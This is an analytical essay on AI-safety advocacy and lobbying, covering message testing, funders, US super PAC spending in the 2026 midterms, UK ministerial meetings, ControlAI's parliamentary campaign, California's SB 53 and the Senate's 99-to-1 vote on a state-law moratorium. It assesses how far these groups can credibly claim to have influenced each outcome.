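Even a candid group may damage public deliberation if it chooses arguments by how well they perform in message tests, which don't measure accuracy. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that vivid cases, such as a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot, can make people think such events are more common than they are. They then recommend using such stories to make AI a more important issue to the public, "regardless of how common they may be". The cases are real and terrible, but a campaign that relies on people misjudging how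 common they are exploits an error that deliberation ought to correct.

Defenders of testing can reply that every message has some effect, and that a group that refuses to measure it is guessing. The companies' side also tests its messages. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026), a report from the consultancy Teneo, describes a randomised test of which arguments about AI shift attitudes in Britain, alongside polls of 2,004 adults and 102 members of Parliament. If only one side tests its messages, the public will hear that side's case put more skilfully.

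Researchers can also test how messages affect people's understanding. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends that advocates define AI as computer technology that finds patterns in huge amounts of data, distinguish it from human intelligence and emphasise the people who design and operate it. This framing helps readers see who is responsible for a biased system. But it isn't neutral, because someone who thinks of AI as pattern-finding under human direction may find it harder to take seriously the idea that AI agents could act against their developers' wishes.

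No frame suits every purpose, so it matters whether people hear more than one. In a 2003 experiment, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people differently framed articles about campaign finance and let some of them discuss the issue afterwards. The frames lost their influence when people who had read different articles talked, but not when everyone had read the same one. A tested slogan therefore does less harm to deliberation when its audience also talks with people who have heard a different one.

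That safeguard would fail if every campaign followed the same rankings. The groups that know most about catastrophic risk would all talk about jobs, children and water. Few people would hear the case for or against worrying about extinction, so the next survey would probably find that the public ranked extinction last.

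## Records of money and lawmaking

A few people who made fortunes in technology provide most of the large sums that fund marches, message tests and briefings for lawmakers. Some of them also own shares in AI companies. Researchers can trace some of the money through election filings and funders' announcements, but its effects are much harder to establish.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In autumn 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten. The money is for technical safety work and the infrastructure around it, so campaigners can't expect much of it. One grant of $20 million would be more than 30 times what the campaign group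 PauseAI says it has spent outside the United States since 2023.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, on the advice of recommenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender three times, struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 but by 2025 saw more good ones than the fund could support. He also thinks applying for grants distorts people's work, because they worry whether a funder will understand it.

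The Future of Life Institute both receives and makes grants. Its wealth comes largely from one gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated tokens that the institute valued at about $665 million. In the same year, Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the main funders of work on AI risk, invested in Anthropic, one of the companies creating that risk. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round.

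Small donors matter most in elections. Companies and charities can't give to candidates for Congress, and in 2026 one person could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election. Astral Codex Ten told readers that billionaires had covered most of the obvious causes, but that candidates and some partisan groups still needed small donations.

ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250–600 million a year to AI safety as a whole. The width of that range gives an idea of how incomplete the records are.

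### Charities, advocacy groups and super PACs

American non-profits in this field usually take one of two legal forms, each named after a paragraph of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may not support or oppose any candidate, and lobbying for or against particular laws must remain a small part of its work.

A charity can choose to follow a formula that lets it spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. A charity with a budget of $2 million could spend $250,000 on lobbying, but only a quarter of that, $62,500, could go on urging the public to contact legislators. Research and general education don't count towards the limit, which is one reason many groups publish reports on AI risk without mentioning a bill.

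A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group that can lobby without limit and can support candidates as long as that isn't its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, but it doesn't have to name them publicly. A super PAC exists to influence elections. It can accept unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on advertising, but it can't coordinate that spending with a candidate and must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

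Groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation combine super PACs with 501(c)(4)s. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, has one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, is a 501(c)(4) with ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). When a 501(c)(4) passes a donor's money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing may list only the 501(c)(4), not the original donor.

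### Following the election money

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer. By February 2026 it planned to spend $125 million, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

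Its main super PAC's filings show a much smaller sum. The super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, and exactly $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) gives nearly the same total, $75.5 million. About 99% of that total came from four people: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

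Money that was promised but not given probably explains much of the gap. After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* described the $140 million as "committed" and reported that Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. Build American AI may have received some of the rest. Even totals based on filings can be wrong. Citation Needed's figure of $80.8 million for the whole network probably counts $5 million twice, because one of the network's super PACs had received that sum from another.

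On the other side, Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). The total included $20 million that Anthropic (2026) had given in February. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that the group could not use either gift to influence an election. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. The public cannot check most of the $80 million against a list of donors, and so knows less about who funded Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency in AI, than about who funded Leading the Future's super PACs.

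| Sum | Where the figure comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million for Leading the Future | The network's own announcement | Probably includes promises |
| $75.3 million for its main super PAC, to March 2026 | FEC filings | Omits gifts made directly to Build American AI |
| $80 million for Public First Action, to June 2026 | The group's own statement | Few named donors |
| $40 million from Anthropic to Public First Action | Anthropic's announcements | Doesn't show how the group's other spending changed |

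Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had written New York's AI safety law and was seeking a seat in Manhattan. He lost, although the pro-regulation side had spent more on the race, $15 million to the other side's $8 million, according to later figures from NDTV Profit.

Leading the Future then became cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that by 26 October the network had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Sledge and the observers he interviewed attributed this caution to public anger about data centres and jobs. That is plausible, but UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future also considered primaries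 a better use of money.

By the end, Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Congressional candidates won in 10 of the 17 races where Public First backed them and in 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two not yet called. Those win rates are poor evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Winners also don't always support their backers' positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

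### Counting meetings with ministers

Companies have a clearer advantage in access to the British government. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides useful but fragile figures. It counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

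The 530 figure covers every department, while the ratio covers only DSIT, so it would be wrong to apply it to the whole government. The DSIT figures also don't match, since a ratio of 8.7 to 1 with 28 non-industry meetings implies about 244 industry meetings, but lgonza lists 314.

The same records can produce different counts of meetings. DSIT (2025) published separate entries for the technology secretary's contacts with Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft and Google on 6 and 7 January 2025, but described them all as part of one sequence of talks about the government's AI plan. They could therefore count as one round of talks or at least four meetings. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found 161 meetings with technology companies and lobby groups in the second half of 2024, but 47 were with senior officials rather than ministers.

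Neither count includes informal contact. When researchers asked for lobbying records, DSIT refused because of the cost, according to The Good Lobby's *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation?*. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies that they want to invest or obey the law. Still, only enormous counting errors could reverse an imbalance of this size. Gilens and Page estimated that American business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups, and frequent access like this may be one source of such an advantage.

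### Public First Action and ControlAI

Public First Action is not financially independent of the AI industry. If it raised nothing else in July, Anthropic had supplied about 40% of its money by then. The condition on those gifts restricts less than it seems to. Suppose a group plans to divide $80 million in unrestricted money equally between education and elections. If a company then gives it $40 million for education, the group can move its own $40 million from education to elections, doubling its election budget without breaking the condition.

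The group's leadership is more independent. Republican and Democratic strategists founded and lead the group, and they had political careers before Anthropic funded it. It is harder to judge whether the group's ideas are independent. Anthropic's February announcement listed four priorities it shared with the group: transparency about models, a strong federal framework, controls on chip exports, and rules against AI-enabled bioweapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic may have looked for a group that already agreed with it. A campaign by the group for a law that Anthropic publicly opposed would be much better evidence of independence.

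ControlAI, a British non-profit, campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, a demand that none of the leading AI companies could accept while carrying on with its present plans. After the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argued that this would do nothing about the danger of extinction (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

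ControlAI's people are less independent of the professional AI safety community. Miotti previously worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Connor Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture, runs ControlAI's work in the United States. lgonza recommends giving ControlAI more money but doesn't name its existing donors, so a legislator deciding how much to trust the group would need to ask who they are.

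### New wealth from AI company staff

Anton Leicht expects AI company employees to become a major source of political money when their companies go public. ChinaTalk predicts that this will push Western giving on AI safety well above $1 billion next year. In his 2026 essay *The Flood*, Leicht warns that Washington has only a handful of safety organisations able to use such money, and that most of them follow the same strategy. Donors could give these groups more than they can spend well, which would invite a backlash, or they could give nothing.

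Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, released in June 2026. It combined strong safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group with links to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on the ban and ignored the safety rules. Leicht, who admits that he liked the draft, fears that politicians who want to try a new compromise will learn to keep quiet.

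Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* also praised the draft's plan for independent audits, but said House Democrats and Republican leaders were likely to stop it whatever safety groups did. Later events support the groups that held out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, including a revised one from Trahan, and that none would override stronger state laws. Waiting has produced better drafts but no federal protection, because none of the bills has passed.

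Leicht's remedy is a wider range of organisations. That would make the field less narrow but not more independent. Employees whose wealth depends on AI companies may sincerely want strict rules, yet they will find it easier to support rules that their companies can survive.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Questions about funding can also be used against an organisation. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the plan, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog.

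Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home, and that it demanded his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding the opposition. Encode said that Musk was not funding it. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company's conduct.

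Asking who funds a critic is legitimate, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but messages about a state bill had little to do with his money. A subpoena also costs a group with a few staff far more, relative to its size, than it costs OpenAI. The Midas Project's founder said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute. Other small groups could reasonably conclude that criticising a large company was too expensive, even if they had nothing to hide.

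### Why China has so few independent groups

China's independent AI safety groups have almost no money, even though the country has 539 billionaires. ChinaTalk blames two laws from 2016. The Charity Law puts charities under the Communist Party's leadership, which encourages donors to choose approved causes such as schools and hospitals. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. In the years after it passed, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home.

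Charitable giving in China is small and comes mainly from companies. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, while American charities received $557 billion. Companies supplied 77% of the Chinese total and 7% of the American one. A Chinese group that wanted to criticise AI companies would therefore have to raise money largely from businesses, and the state supervises both the group and its donors.

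State-backed institutions, rather than independent groups, do much of China's AI safety research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has a dedicated safety programme but also builds its own models. ChinaTalk concludes that the main obstacle is material rather than ideological. But material and ideological obstacles are hard to separate, because the laws that restrict funding reflect the Communist Party's view that civil society should deliver services and leave the political agenda to the state.

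### How to judge a claim of credit

Suppose that groups that influenced a law claim credit for it 95% of the time, and groups that had no influence claim credit 90% of the time. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a group influenced a law, hearing the group claim credit should raise that estimate only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

Now suppose the observer finds the group's wording in the law. If that happens in 30% of cases of real influence and 1% of other cases, the chance that the group had real influence rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.01), or about 97%. Political scientists call such evidence a "smoking gun". The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a draft or a dated letter is stronger evidence than any number of impact reports.

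### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI began contacting British legislators in late 2024 without knowing any of them. García Martínez describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Advisers emailed legislators, followed up persistently and offered a 45-minute briefing. They showed legislators the 2023 statement on extinction and its famous signatories, because legislators would not have believed a stranger from a campaign group on her own authority. They then asked each legislator to sign ControlAI's statement and introduce them to a colleague.

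Most of the legislators knew little about AI and had no staff with time to study it. They welcomed the chance to ask basic questions, and by May 2025 one in three had signed. But a short briefing from one side isn't deliberation, and these legislators could not easily check what they heard.

By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters after more than 160 meetings. About three full-time staff did the work. The supporters' statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI and describes superintelligence as a threat to national security. lgonza's assessment ranks the group at or near the top of nine British campaigns for speed of recruitment. The assessment discloses an obvious conflict of interest. Its writers belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on the draft.

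The ranking also depends on which legislators are counted. Only 93 of the 125 that ControlAI recruited sat at Westminster, divided almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in devolved legislatures. That makes about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 2.9 a month. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in about 12 months, or 7.3 a month. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, also averaged about 2.9 MPs a month over five and a half years. ControlAI didn't recruit MPs unusually fast, but its achievement is still impressive, since the other campaigns had far more familiar causes.

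Signatures have led to parliamentary activity but no law. The Lords held two debates. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment giving ministers emergency powers to shut down data centres. On 8 September he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill, and such bills very rarely pass.

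More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. His government refused, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. However, it left room for narrower national security measures, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

ControlAI's draft is very strong evidence that the bill's wording came from the group. Without ControlAI, Parliament would probably not have had this bill in September 2026. The wider interest in the subject has several causes. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) links it to the July break-in at Hugging Face and a similar incident involving Anthropic's models. Miotti himself credits Jacob Coxon's resignation with alerting lawmakers.

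The dates help separate these causes. The 125 signatures, the Lords debates and the shutdown amendment all came before the July incidents, so the incidents can't have caused them. The letter to Burnham came afterwards, so its signatories may have needed less persuading. Some legislators also cared about AI long before ControlAI existed. In one Lords debate, a peer urged the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban, all of which ControlAI wants. He said he had first spoken about AI in the chamber in his twenties (Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks*).

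### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project were its official sponsors, which in California means outside groups that help develop a bill and campaign for it.

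The sponsors of SB 53 have a stronger claim to have influenced its whistleblower protections than its transparency rules. The early version of the bill already protected whistleblowers, months before the governor's expert group published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener added the main transparency rules in July, after the report. However, both ideas had appeared in SB 1047, the stricter Wiener bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and Wiener would very likely have tried again without any particular group's help.

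Companies influenced the result too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, which made it harder for others to argue that no developer could accept it. The legislature also removed a requirement for independent audits. A group that counts the bill as a victory should also acknowledge this loss, but impact reports seldom mention it.

The federal draft by Trahan and Obernolte copied much of the law's approach to transparency, according to Transformer. Public First, which supported the law, helped Wiener win a seat in Congress in November 2026, where he may write further AI legislation.

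### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had. Few members of the public knew about the ban either, and Culpepper would expect organised business to win under those conditions.

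Opposition quickly grew to include 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions, child-safety groups, AI safety organisations and Steve Bannon. Leicht calls the alliance "almost impossibly broad". In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by offering Marsha Blackburn a five-year version with exemptions. She accepted, then withdrew her support a day later. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

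The opposition was much weaker than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted for removal, because the ban was already lost and nobody gained by voting to keep it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, its opponents needed only four Republicans. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins were already critical of it. The outcome therefore depended on one or two more senators and on whether Blackburn would keep her deal with Cruz.

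Many groups pressed her, but she also had her own reasons, since the ban threatened a law in her state, Tennessee, that protected musicians from AI imitations of their voices. If the governors, the child-safety groups and Bannon could each have defeated the ban alone, it would still have failed without any one of them. Crediting a group or person only when the outcome depended on them would then leave all of them with no credit, although the ban would probably have survived if they had all stayed silent. Dividing the credit would require knowing what persuaded the last few senators, and senators have little reason to report that accurately.

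The July 2025 win also blocked only one proposal. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that December, and the idea returned in the Trahan–Obernolte draft, so groups that had won in July had to win the same argument again.

### Failures that nobody records

Successful campaigns leave more evidence than failed ones. lgonza compared ControlAI with eight well-known and relatively successful campaigns. The comparison makes ControlAI's speed more impressive, but it doesn't show how often briefing legislators fails. A group that spends a year on briefings and wins no support is unlikely to publish a report. If 40 groups each had a 5% chance of seeing a law they wanted pass for reasons unrelated to their work, about two would have a success to describe, and the other 38 would be hard to find.

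A large number of supporters is a doubtful sign of success. Zero Hour recruited 246 parliamentarians, nearly twice as many as ControlAI, but its climate bill has not become law. Friends of the Earth campaigned successfully for the Climate Change Act of 2008, but it had over 100 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

Funders could improve these records cheaply. Before paying for a campaign, they could ask the group to write down which decision it wanted to change, whom it would try to persuade and what it expected to happen without its work. They could then publish that forecast with the result, even if the group failed.
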